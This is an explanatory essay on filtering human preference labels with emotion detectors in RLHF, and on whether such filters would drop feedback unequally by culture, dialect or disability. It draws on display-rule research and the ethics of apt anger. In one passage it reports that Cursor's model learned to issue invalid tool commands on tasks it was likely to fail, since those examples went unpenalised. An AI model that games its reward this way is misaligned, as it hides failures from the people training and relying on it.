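# Whose preference labels are discarded when affect detectors filter human feedback

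## Preference labels, affect detectors and how a filter joins them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chat models on people's judgements. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user of the product, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. That record is a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer.

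Tired or angry raters may give poor labels because they choose carelessly, or for reasons that have little to do with the answers. One conceivable remedy is an affect filter, which drops or down-weights labels when an affect detector's score crosses a threshold. An affect detector is software that assigns an emotion or an emotional intensity to a person from face, voice, text or bodily signals. But people differ in how they show emotion, and a detector may misread some of them more often than others. The filter could then remove more feedback from raters of some cultures and ethnic groups, and from neurodivergent or disabled raters, than from everyone else.

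### How a preference label is made and used

In the simplest interface, the rater clicks on the better of two responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used in some early work, that allows no tie. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a binary signal, which removes the difference between a strong preference and a weak one. The label is also only relative, so when both responses are wrong, the rater still picks the less wrong one.

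Professional workers, usually hired through a vendor, supply most of the preference data for the best-known models. According to Lambert, a typical contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Users of AI products also give feedback, in some products by choosing between two answers shown side by side and in others by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer.

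*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then train a reward model, a separate model that learns from the preference labels to score responses. Finally, they adjust the fine-tuned model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing too far from its starting behavior.

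The reward model usually rests on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training moves the scores until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 60 prefer A. The gap that fits those labels exactly is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Now let a filter drop 25 labels, 20 of which favoured A. The remaining labels split 40 to 35 and the gap shrinks to about 0.13, though nobody has changed their mind. Had the 25 dropped labels split 15 to 10, like the whole set, the gap would have stayed at 0.41. So the damage to the scores depends on whether the people a filter removes judge differently from the people it keeps. (A real reward model fits many pairs at once and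 matches each only approximately, but the direction of the effect is the same.)

Developers have ordinary reasons to remove labels. Errors in labels may often fail to average out, although the usual assumption is that they do, because each rater's answer is treated as a noisy sample of one stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding any opinion, or construct one on the spot. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that sustained stress could also push many raters' labels in the same direction. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which noisy or flipped labels made the trained model markedly worse. It lists the existing remedies, which include filtering, softening the labels so that no single one counts as certain, and using training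 objectives that tolerate errors.

Discarding labels is therefore routine and can have large effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Unlike a consistency filter, which at least relies on the answers themselves, an affect filter relies on the apparent emotional state of the person who gave them.

### What affect detectors take in and put out

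A face detector scores a photograph or video frame for each emotion in a fixed list. Its training labels generally come from onlookers. For *EmoNet-Face* (2025), a benchmark of computer-generated faces, annotators used a slider from 1 to 7 to rate how far each category "seems to describe what this person seems to be feeling", and were told to trust their gut. A detector trained on such labels predicts what observers would think of a face. Because these faces are generated, there is no felt emotion to check the labels against. The instructions also advised annotators to close their eyes and breathe for about ten seconds before each new face, on the grounds that relaxed people would notice more nuance. An affect filter rests on much the same hunch, that annotators' emotional state affects how well they judge.

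Voice detectors analyze features of a recording such as pitch, loudness and pace. Intel's *Do They See What We See?* describes a companion benchmark of 4,692 synthetic speech clips, sorted into the same 40 emotion categories as the faces. Commercial systems give similar output. When Tech Brew (2025) tried the voice interface of Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-measuring software, the screen showed perceived notes of "confusion" or "relief" beside the conversation.

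Text detectors range from word lists, which count matches, to large language models, which can place a whole message on a scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who propose such tools for auditing chatbots' answers, warn that they "do not reveal inner state" because sarcasm inverts the apparent sentiment of a sentence and politeness can hide how strongly someone feels. A click contains no words, so a text detector needs a rater's written comments or, for product users, the surrounding conversation.

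Some detectors measure bodily signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and electrical activity in the brain. They typically output a level of arousal or stress rather than a named emotion. Because they need a wearable device or electrodes, they are the least likely choice for remote annotators.

Any of these signals can also serve as feedback. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) is an example from robotics, where button presses and side-by-side comparisons tire people and interrupt what they are doing. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, count facial expressions and undirected remarks as implicit feedback, meaning information a person gives off without intending to rate anything. They also hold that all feedback depends on the state of the person giving it,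 including how exhausted they are. A frown may be a reaction to a bad answer or a sign that the person is having a bad day, and the detector gives it the same score in both cases.

### The four choices in an affect filter

Anyone who builds an affect filter has to settle on a signal, a target state, a threshold and an action.

The signal is whichever of the four inputs the detector will use. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, existing preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses and the label, often a timestamp, and only sometimes a rater identifier; they usually lack direct measures of the rater's state. A developer who wanted a face or voice filter would have to start recording raters at work.

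The target state is the condition that disqualifies a label. Anger, distress and flatness (little visible emotion, taken as a sign of boredom or fatigue) are all plausible targets, and the choice affects whose labels are discarded. A filter for anger will rarely discard labels from someone whose face moves very little, but a filter for flatness may discard many of them.

The threshold is the score at which the detector flags a label as coming from a disqualifying state. Lowering it raises both the sensitivity, which is the share of angry raters the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of calm raters it flags. A developer can apply one threshold to everybody or compare each rater with their own usual score. A single threshold is simpler, but it treats a person whose resting expression looks stern as always a little angry.

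When a label is flagged, the filter can drop that label, drop every label from that rater, or keep the label at a reduced weight. Dropping all of a rater's labels is the harshest action, since a few mistaken flags can then remove everything that person contributed.

The closest published work to an affect filter is a master's dissertation from the University of Coimbra, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025). It presents a system that ranks the available annotators for each new item by their past accuracy, their mood on a scale of 1 to 10, and their fatigue. Fatigue begins at 50 labels over two work periods and rises a level with every 20 more. The system acts before an item has a label, by making annotators in a low mood less likely to receive it. In tests on five standard datasets, annotators made fewer errors and the trained model became slightly more accurate.

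However, those annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that each extra point of mood adds 6% to accuracy, which made mood almost certain to be useful. The system also knew every annotator's mood exactly, without a detector. The tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, had right answers to score against, which preference labels lack. The dissertation shows that such a system can be built, but it gives no evidence that filtering real raters by mood would improve preference data.

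### From a feeling to a discarded label

A rater's emotion can lead to a missing label in four steps: the rater feels the emotion, the rater shows it, the detector produces an output, and the filter discards the label. Groups of raters can differ at each step.

Raters' feelings can differ because their working conditions do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a small number of vendors organise much of the work, sometimes with teams concentrated in one region that share the same schedules and material. If raters in one region handle more distressing prompts, even a perfect detector would correctly flag them more often. How people express their feelings also varies with individual differences, such as autism or facial paralysis, and with display rules, the social norms about which emotions one may express, how strongly and to whom. The detector can give different scores to equally calm people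 because of their skin tone, accent or dialect. Even when scores are equal, the filtering rule can cause unequal losses. For instance, a rule that removes raters after a fixed number of flags is most likely to remove those who label the most.

Gaps between groups at different links may add up or cancel out. If a detector often wrongly detects anger in a group that seldom shows it, it might flag that group at about the average rate but be wrong about most of the people it flags. So neither a detector's audited error rate nor a finding that one culture is more reserved than another is enough on its own to show whose labels are discarded.

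### What developers are known to do

The best-documented case of a large AI company tracking its users' frustration became public when Anthropic accidentally released the readable source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant, on 31 March 2026. Kim (2026) published an analysis, *The Claude Code Source Leak*, the same day. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that the code contains a word list that matches profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks" in what users type, and appears to log that the user was negative. Kim told the magazine that the signal does not change the model's responses and is "just a product health metric", used to see whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* reported that Boris Cherny, who created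 Claude Code, confirmed that the counts go on a dashboard.

Nothing in this coverage shows Anthropic using the list to filter training data. A developer who read the code also found a fuller mood classifier, used only for Anthropic employees, that invites a frustrated employee to share the transcript. This collects more data from upset people, whereas an affect filter would collect less. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Scientific American that a signal gathered for one purpose can end up being used for others that users never agreed to.

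A Google study, *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), comes closer to training data. It used a language model to detect sentiment in about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 of the company's developers and an internal coding assistant. The model found positive or negative sentiment, mostly negative, in about 8% of turns, while developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 0.6%. Its labels matched human judgement 75% of the time overall and 85% of the time for negative turns. Developers often paste in error messages, and the model labelled these as anger until the researchers added a step to remove them.

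Nam and colleagues suggest using the scores to select strongly positive and strongly negative conversations for training. This selects by emotion but keeps the angry conversations, because they show where the model fails. They acknowledge that personality and stress affect what people write, and name programming experience and familiarity with AI as user characteristics to study next. They report no comparison by culture, dialect or disability.

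Attempts to learn from users' reactions in chat logs have had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback, such as a complaint or a rephrased request, in two public collections of conversations. When GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had to label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it marked contained none. The researchers then had it rewrite answers using users' complaints and trained other models on the results. With one of the collections, Vicuna-7B's score rose from 6.09 to 6.68 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 24.5 on the harder WildBench. Praise was also a questionable signal, because some users gave it when the model had complied with a harmful request.

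Other companies have made users' reactions part of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million Meta AI conversations, a tenth of which had drawn a "love" reaction. The model favoured warm farewells and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertised a voice interface that improves itself by optimising for users' happiness and satisfaction. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns user responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours.

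Cursor's engineers used to discard examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. They found that the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples were never penalised. By the same logic, a system that learned continuously from users and discarded feedback from angry ones would stop penalising answers that make people angry, though nobody has tested this.

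None of these is an affect filter on preference labels. Searches of the research literature found no laboratory or vendor that runs one, and no direct measurement of how many labels such a filter would remove from one group compared with another. The searches did not cover patents or annotation vendors' own documents. Finding nothing is also weak evidence because, as Lambert notes, no open model as of 2026 has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. For now, whether such a filter would affect groups unequally must be inferred from studies of the separate links.

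## Deciding whether a rater's emotion makes a label unreliable

If angry or exhausted raters gave worthless labels, discarding those labels would lose little information, whoever gave them. The case for an affect filter therefore depends on emotion changing raters' preferences for reasons unrelated to the answers they are comparing. This is plausible in theory, and some experiments show that mood can affect judgements, but those experiments did not involve people comparing chatbots' answers.

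### How strain could shift many labels in the same direction

The best argument for filtering is that raters' work may distress them enough to affect their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways this could happen. A worker might label violent or abusive material for a safety project and then compare chatbot answers while still upset by it. The comparisons themselves might also be distressing, because some prompts concern self-harm, abuse or a personal crisis. They predict that raters under sustained strain will come to favour answers that open with sympathy, validate the user without conditions and put off practical advice, but that strain will make little difference on factual questions.

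Their model of what this does to a dataset is short. Let p be the probability that a rater in an ordinary state prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose that strain changes it to p + d. (Here d is a change in probability, whereas in the Bradley–Terry formula it was a gap between scores.) If raters give a fraction f of the labels under strain, the expected share of labels favouring A is

(1 − f) × p + f × (p + d) = p + f × d.

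With f = 0.2 and d = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting ten times as many labels only produces a more precise estimate of 53%. Moods that push some raters towards A and others towards B matter less because their effects tend to cancel out as labels accumulate.

Developers' usual checks could easily miss this kind of shift. Removing raters who disagree with their colleagues does not help if the colleagues are under the same strain. Testing the reward model on labels held back from training does not help either, because the same raters gave those labels too, so the model will appear to predict people's preferences well.

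A filter could reduce the shift without being very accurate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector flags 70% of the labels given under strain and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 labels, 200 come from strained raters, and the filter discards 140 of those along with 160 of the rest. Strained raters then account for 60 of the remaining 700 labels, and the shift falls from 3 points to about 1.3. More than half of the distortion is gone, though more than half of the discarded labels had nothing wrong with them. (This assumes that the wrongly flagged raters judge like everybody else, which is exactly what one would doubt if the detector misreads particular groups.)

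Shared working conditions also reduce how much a large workforce can tell a developer. Teammates tend to give similar answers, so each additional one adds less information than a stranger would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measure the loss with the Kish design effect, a standard formula from survey sampling. It divides the number of raters by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ,

where n is the size of a team and ρ is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams. With teams of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters count as about 48 independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, they count as about 25.

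This correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift but makes it much harder to detect. With 1,000 independent raters giving one label each, the standard error on an even split is about 1.6 points, so a 3-point shift would be barely detectable. With 48, the standard error is about 7 points, and the shift would be too small to distinguish from noise.

Clustering also affects whose labels a filter discards. If a thousand raters work in five teams of 200 and one team is under strain, f is 0.2. A perfectly accurate filter would discard only that team's labels, and if it were the only team in its country, the dataset would lose that country's views.

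The model's numbers are all illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of such a shift in preference raters. They propose an audit rather than a filter. It would compare models' answers to 200 prompts, some distressing and some neutral, to look for the predicted excess of sympathy. They accept that finding this excess would not show that strained raters caused it. Their hypothesis would lose support if labels were stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions. They suggest that, if it is right, better support and fair pay for workers might improve the data.

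### What experiments show about mood and judgement

Psychologists have often found that a passing mood affects unrelated judgements. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which a newspaper article changed people's mood and then their estimates of risk, or finding a coin in a copying machine changed how satisfied they were with their lives. The usual explanation is that people judge something partly by how they feel about it, and mistake their existing mood for a reaction to it. Bad moods may also make people worse at the task itself. Mortágua cites laboratory findings that they can disrupt working memory and reduce comprehension, both of which a rater needs to compare two long answers.

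However, some of these effects looked much smaller once researchers pooled the evidence. In their meta-analysis *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies. People in these experiments felt disgust for an irrelevant reason, such as a bad smell or taste, before or while they judged how wrong an action was. Disgust made their judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, lowered the estimate to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper bound, because many of the studies had confounds.

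By a rough conversion, this effect is much smaller than the strain model's d of 0.15. If raters' leanings towards A or B follow a bell curve, a push of 0.11 standard deviations turns an even split into about 54 to 46, so d would be about 0.04. A d of 0.15 would require a push of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Months of distressing work may well affect people more than a bad smell does, and anger may act differently from disgust, but a developer should not assume that d is large.

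It is not clear that a bad mood makes judgement worse. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, a review of research on emotion and decisions, presents two theories that predict opposite effects. One is that people in a bad mood take more risks in the hope of cheering themselves up. The other is that they pay more attention to what could go wrong and decide more carefully. The review describes a study that gave the second theory more support. If that theory carries over to labelling, an irritable rater might be unusually good at finding the faults in an answer.

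The closest evidence to preference labelling concerns affective priming, in which an earlier emotional stimulus influences how people perceive the next one. In *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025) analysed 890,851 English and 147,949 Mandarin annotations of short speech clips. Annotators heard unrelated clips in random order and scored each from 1 to 7 on several scales, including valence (how negative or positive the speaker sounded). The researchers compared each score with the average that other annotators gave the same clip, then looked at the annotator's scores from the previous two minutes. After valence scores of 1, 1 and 2, the next score averaged 0.69 points lower than expected. After a run of neutral scores, there was almost no difference. The pattern was similar in both languages.

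That is a sizeable effect on a seven-point scale, but it may not all be priming. The preceding context was measured by the annotator's own scores, so someone who habitually scores low would produce the same pattern without any priming. Extreme runs were also rare. In the English data, 616 valence scores followed a run of purely negative ones and 3,492 followed a run of purely positive ones, compared with 62,740 that followed neutral runs.

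If a model predicts labels more accurately after filtering, that does not show that the remaining labels are sound, because a systematic distortion can be easy to learn. In the same study, annotators agreed much less about the clips whose valence scores priming had probably affected most, yet a model trained on the whole English collection predicted those scores better than it predicted the less affected ones. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues think this is because priming pushes scores to the extremes, which are easier to predict. The results are less consistent for models trained on the affected clips. *Analyzing the Effect of Affective Priming on Emotional Annotations* (2023), an earlier version of the work, found that less affected labels made better training data for valence.

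Earlier stimuli can also improve a label. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, had crowdworkers rate 2,574 clips cut from monologues by 28 speakers, with eight workers for each clip. In one condition workers heard the clips in random order, and in the other they heard the clips from each stretch of speech in their original order. Hearing them in the original order raised the average valence score by only about 0.1 points but brought the scores closer to the speakers' ratings of their own feelings. These workers agreed with each other slightly less, so here too agreement did not reliably indicate accuracy.

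Annotators may tire of something they see repeatedly and could become stricter about it as a session goes on. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, checked for this in one annotator who was marking passages as annoying. In one set, the annotator marked about 17% of passages in the first half and 18% in the second. This is only one person on one task. The paper also makes the point that a reader worn down by repetition is a realistic reader. This applies to chatbots too, since a rater who has read the same canned apology two hundred times may resemble a regular user more closely than a fresh rater does.

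### Anger at the answer and anger at something else

Psychologists distinguish integral emotion, which comes from the thing being judged, from incidental emotion, which comes from something else. Västfjäll and colleagues describe integral emotion as a genuine reaction to the target that lets people tell good options from bad ones. The argument for filtering concerns incidental emotion. When an insulting answer makes a rater angry, the anger is integral and is part of the judgement the developer is paying for.

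Suppose a user with a strong Nigerian accent asks a chatbot how to do better in job interviews. Answer A gives ten useful tips, but adds that the accent makes people sound less intelligent and that the user should get rid of it. Answer B gives five tips and doesn't criticize the accent. Two raters compare the answers and both choose B. The affect detector gives each rater an anger score of 0.8, above the filter's threshold of 0.7.

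The detector correctly identifies both raters as angry, but the filter should discard only the first rater's label. She has just learned that the vendor will not pay her for a rejected batch. She wants to finish, so she picks the shorter answer without reaching the remark about accents, and she would have picked the shorter answer in any pair that hour. The second rater was calm until he read the remark. His anger at it is why he prefers B, and it is a good reason.

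The second kind of mistake can change the result. Suppose 100 raters compare these answers and 20 of them share the user's accent. All 20 choose B. The other 80 mostly overlook the remark and split 48 to 32 in favour of A, so B wins by 52 to 48. If the filter discards the labels of 15 of the 20 because their anger showed, A wins by 48 to 37. In the strain model, these raters' anger belongs in p, their ordinary preference, so filtering it out creates a shift that was not there before.

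Timing helps somewhat to tell the two kinds apart. If a rater looked angry before the answers appeared, the answers did not cause the anger. But emotions can linger from one item to the next. In *Affective Priming Score*, Gutierrez Maestro, Banaee and Loutfi (2025) studied recordings of brain activity from people watching sequences of emotional film clips, and found that models tended to confuse one clip's emotion with the previous clip's. Removing the most affected stretches of data reduced these errors. A rater's anger at an insulting answer could likewise persist while they label the next, harmless pair, and a detector that reads bodily signals might flag the wrong label.

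One could also show the rater the same pair on a different day. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions to detect answers that don't reflect a stable preference. The first rater would quite possibly change her mind about the interview tips, and the second would not. Repeating the pair should reveal the effect of a bad afternoon, but it would fail for the sustained strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have in mind, because a rater under strain for months may give the same distorted answer both times.

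Often it will be impossible to separate incidental from integral emotion cleanly. Västfjäll and colleagues expect the two to occur together regularly, since people are always in some mood, and to combine into a single feeling. A rater who slept badly may be angrier about the remark on accents than he would otherwise be, and still be right about which answer is worse.

Another problem with a filter that looks for strong displays of emotion, such as visible anger, is that it would probably miss many of the low moods that are most likely to distort a label. In experiments that Västfjäll and colleagues review, people's moods stopped affecting their judgements once they noticed that the mood came from something irrelevant, such as the rain, and people sometimes overcorrected. Strong emotions usually have an obvious cause, so they should affect unrelated judgements less than a vague low mood does.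 Anger may be a partial exception, because it can affect how people interpret events even when they know its source. Chronically anxious people also kept relying on their mood after being reminded of its source.

### Whether discounting anger wrongs the rater

Some anger is justified, and philosophers have asked whether it is fair to disregard people because they are angry. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2017) disputes the counterproductivity critique. Hildebrand and Jackson, discussing her work, describe this critique as the claim that people ought to avoid anger because it gets in the way of resolving the wrong. Srinivasan grants that anger often makes things worse but argues that it can still be apt. Apt anger must respond to a real moral violation, the angry person must know of the violation and be angry because of it, and the anger must be proportionate. The second rater's anger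 at the remark about accents could meet all these conditions.

Srinivasan also describes how people avoid engaging with anger by explaining it away. A misogynist who calls a woman shrill treats her anger as the product of a bad character, so he never has to consider whether she has a reason for it. An affect filter involves no such contempt, but it similarly treats a rater's anger as measurement error and removes the label before anybody looks at what made the rater angry.

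Srinivasan calls the resulting harm affective injustice, in which victims of injustice have to choose between responding with the anger it deserves and acting in their own interest. A rater who knew about the filter would face a minor version of this choice, between hiding justified anger and having the label discarded. Srinivasan compares affective injustice to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for harms such as treating someone as an unreliable witness because of a prejudiced stereotype. Epistemic injustice seems to better describe what a filter might do to a rater, whose judgement would no longer count. But the term applies only if prejudice influences whose anger the filter flags or the decision to distrust that anger.

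The best reply is one Srinivasan quotes from the philosopher Glen Pettigrove, who points to psychological studies suggesting that even moral anger impairs judgement about other things. Someone angry about work is more likely to come home and kick the cat, and also "more likely to believe the cat deserves it". A developer could accept that the second rater's anger was apt and still not trust his labels on the next ten pairs. Srinivasan answers that how much anger harms judgement is largely an empirical question, that anger can also be a source of moral knowledge, and that people may have no duty to give up apt anger to weigh evidence more neutrally.

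That last point is less convincing for paid labelling than for politics, since the rater agreed to weigh two answers fairly. A developer can also discard a label and still accept that the anger behind it was justified. The first rater may have every right to be furious about her pay, but her fury is not evidence about the quality of interview tips. However, Pettigrove's reply supports discarding only the labels that come after the insult, not the label on the insulting answer itself, where a filter that scores each label separately is most likely to find anger.

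The filter might be better if it spared apt anger, but the developer would have to judge which anger is apt. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, accepts much of Srinivasan's argument but notes that calling anger a fitting response to a moral violation requires an independent theory of what counts as a violation. A developer would need to decide whether the remark about accents was wrong before deciding whether to keep the labels of people it angered, and raters' views are part of what the developer is trying to collect. Asking raters to explain their anger would help, but might not settle whether it is apt. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, rejects Srinivasan's condition that a person's own reason for anger must match the fact that justifies it. If Fakhoury is right, a rater could give a poor explanation and still be aptly angry.

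A rule against showing anger is much harder for some raters to follow than for others. A defender of filtering might say that raters may feel whatever they like as long as they do not show it, and a filter that reads faces or voices would indeed pass a furious rater with a still face and a level voice. Srinivasan considers the same suggestion about politics and replies that whether people can hide their anger depends on how they were brought up. People whose culture taught them never to grimace or raise their voice can be angry without doing either. For others, doing these things is part of being angry, and they could not easily stop without long retraining.

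## Checking how cultural rules about showing emotion change what a detector sees

In 1969, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the idea of display rules, the social norms about showing emotion. Ekman (1993) recalls that they wanted to explain how people everywhere might share the same basic expressions and still look so different around other people. If they are right, even a detector that reads faces perfectly records only the expressions a rater was brought up to show.

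In *Culture and Emotional Expression*, Matsumoto describes six ways people may handle an emotion under a display rule: show it as they feel it, show less of it, show more of it, show nothing, add a second expression that comments on it, or mask it with a different one. To an affect detector, an angry rater who shows less anger gets a lower anger score, one who shows nothing may look bored, and one who masks the anger with a smile may register as happy.

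### The experiment behind the idea

The first evidence came from an experiment Friesen ran in the early 1970s. According to *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling* (Girard and McDuff, 2017), he secretly filmed 25 Japanese and 25 American university students as they watched stressful films. When they watched alone, the two groups made much the same faces. Matsumoto reports a correlation of 0.88 between how often the Americans and the Japanese displayed each emotion. When a higher-status experimenter sat with them, the Japanese students smiled more, while the Americans kept showing their negative feelings. Ekman and Friesen concluded that the Japanese students were following a rule against showing such feelings to a superior.

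That conclusion goes further than the data. Matsumoto, Takeuchi and colleagues (1998), in *The contribution of individualism vs. collectivism to cross-national differences in display rules*, point out that the experiment never measured display rules. The researchers measured facial expressions and inferred a rule from the difference. The Japanese students may have been smiling at the experimenter out of courtesy rather than to hide a feeling.

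Alan Fridlund, a psychologist who came to reject the theory, recalls in Emotion Researcher's *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* that its supporters attributed any mismatch between face and feeling to display rules. If they take a match as confirmation that expressions are universal, it is hard to see what result could count against the theory.

This dispute matters less for an affect filter than for psychology, because the experimenter's presence changed one group's faces more than the other's, whatever the reason, and a detector would have recorded the change. A bigger problem is that the evidence comes from only fifty students from two countries, and as late as 1990 no other study had compared spontaneous expressions across cultures.

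### What people think they should show

Matsumoto (1990) later asked people about the rules directly in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*. He had 42 American and 45 Japanese students rate how appropriate photographed expressions would be in eight situations, such as alone, with friends or with someone of higher status. He expected a collectivist culture, which puts the group's needs ahead of the individual's, to discourage negative emotion among insiders and tolerate more of it towards outsiders. Broadly as he expected, Americans rated some negative emotions as more appropriate among friends and family than the Japanese did, and the Japanese rated some as more appropriate towards outsiders.

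How much emotion raters show depends heavily on who they imagine is watching through the webcam, so calling one culture expressive and another reserved is too simple. A Japanese rater might hide anger from a supervisor but show it freely to a chatbot. The standard questionnaire covers only family, friends, colleagues and strangers.

That questionnaire dates from the 1998 study, which surveyed 601 students in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia. For each of 14 emotion words and each kind of relationship, students chose one of the six options above or "some other response". They also answered questions about how individualist they were. The researchers had predicted that individualism would account for most of the differences between countries, but it accounted for about 30%.

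The largest survey of this kind, *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues, 2008), covered more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. People generally endorsed some control over showing emotion, and endorsed showing more of it to insiders than to outsiders. People in individualist countries endorsed more open expression, and Girard and McDuff note that this was especially true of positive emotions. The country averages in Matsumoto's chart range only from about 0.39 to 0.51 on an index of overall expressivity, and the chart does not show how much people within a country differ from each other.

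Girard and McDuff describe how Rychlowska and colleagues reanalyzed the same data by counting how many countries had contributed to each nation's present population since 1500. People in countries with more varied origins endorsed more open expression, even after the researchers accounted for individualism. The proposed reason is that people who share few customs need clearer signals to understand and trust each other.

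What people believe they should show can differ from what they do show. *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?* (Yeung, Lun and colleagues, 2026) is closer to measuring behaviour. It analyses answers from 12,549 people in 48 nations, mostly students, about how often they felt and how often they expressed each of 30 emotions. On average, people expressed negative emotions less often than they felt them, by 0.60 standard deviations. The gap was largest in Switzerland, at 1.16, and smallest in Ghana, at 0.13. It was almost the same in the two countries of Friesen's experiment, at 0.55 in the United States and 0.57 in Japan.

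Individualism did not significantly predict the size of this gap, but economic and social development did. Each of three development measures explained about a quarter of the variation between countries, and people in richer countries with more trusted institutions held back more. Yeung and colleagues suggest that people who can file a complaint and expect an answer have less need to look upset. They found the same pattern in a second sample of 19,690 people in 65 nations. After they corrected for running many tests, development was reliably related to the gaps for hostility, sleepiness and sluggishness, but not to the gap for anger, the emotion a filter is most likely to target.

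### What cameras record

The best evidence relevant to a face filter comes from measurements of people's faces. McDuff, Girard and el Kaliouby used software to measure smiling and brow furrowing in 740,984 people from 12 countries while they watched television advertisements. According to Girard and McDuff's summary of the results, people from more individualist countries furrowed their brows more overall. They also smiled more than people from less individualist countries when watching in market research facilities, but less when watching at home.

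This reversal matters because raters may work in a vendor's office or at home. A filter that treats an unsmiling face as disengaged could discard more labels from raters in collectivist countries when they work on site, and fewer when they work from home. An anger detector will probably look for furrowed brows, but people also furrow their brows when they concentrate, as raters must when they compare two long answers.

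Girard and McDuff then looked only at smiling in research facilities, using data from 866,726 people in 31 countries. They measured how much of an advertisement each person spent smiling, using the one during which that person smiled most. The country averages ranged from 1.68% in Indonesia to 12.53% in the United States. People in individualist countries smiled more, but only historical diversity had a significant effect once the analysis included affluence, population density and other factors.

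Some of these gaps may come from the advertisements, since viewers in each country saw a different set. The samples were also uneven, with 332,673 people from India and 897 from the United States. If the software misses more smiles in some groups than in others, that would distort the comparison too.

The table lists these figures on smiling beside the average answers Yeung and colleagues collected about how often people express emotions. Their scale runs from 1 (never) to 9 (all the time), with 5 meaning daily.

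| Country | Share of the advertisement spent smiling | Expresses positive emotions | Expresses negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7.75% | 5.57 | 4.12 |
| China | 3.37% | 5.01 | 3.38 |
| Hong Kong | 4.12% | 4.26 | 3.32 |
| Japan | 2.78% | 4.27 | 3.88 |
| Nigeria | 4.58% | 5.51 | 4.03 |
| Pakistan | 7.81% | 5.50 | 4.44 |
| United Kingdom | 9.34% | 4.25 | 3.20 |
| United States | 12.53% | 5.24 | 3.77 |

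The Japanese participants smiled much less than the Americans and reported expressing positive emotions less often, so a flatness filter might well discard more of their labels. But they reported expressing negative emotions slightly more often, so these answers give no reason to expect an anger filter to discard fewer of their labels.

British participants smiled more than those in all but two of the 31 countries, yet British students reported expressing positive emotions less often than students anywhere else in the 48-nation survey. The two studies measured different people in different ways, and people in different countries may use the answer scale differently. Still, a developer who relied on one study would make the opposite guess about British raters from a developer who relied on the other.

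Setting can also matter more than culture. Matsumoto describes photographs of 84 judo athletes from 35 countries at the 2004 Olympics. None of the silver medallists smiled on losing the final, but 54 of the 56 athletes at the medal ceremonies smiled when they received their medals. North American and Western European, East Asian and other athletes did not differ significantly at either moment. A later analysis, reported in The Psychologist, found that athletes' first expressions just after a match were similar, but that athletes from collectivist cultures then tended to mask theirs more. A detector that averages over a minute of video would therefore be more affected by a culture's display rules than one that captures the first reaction.

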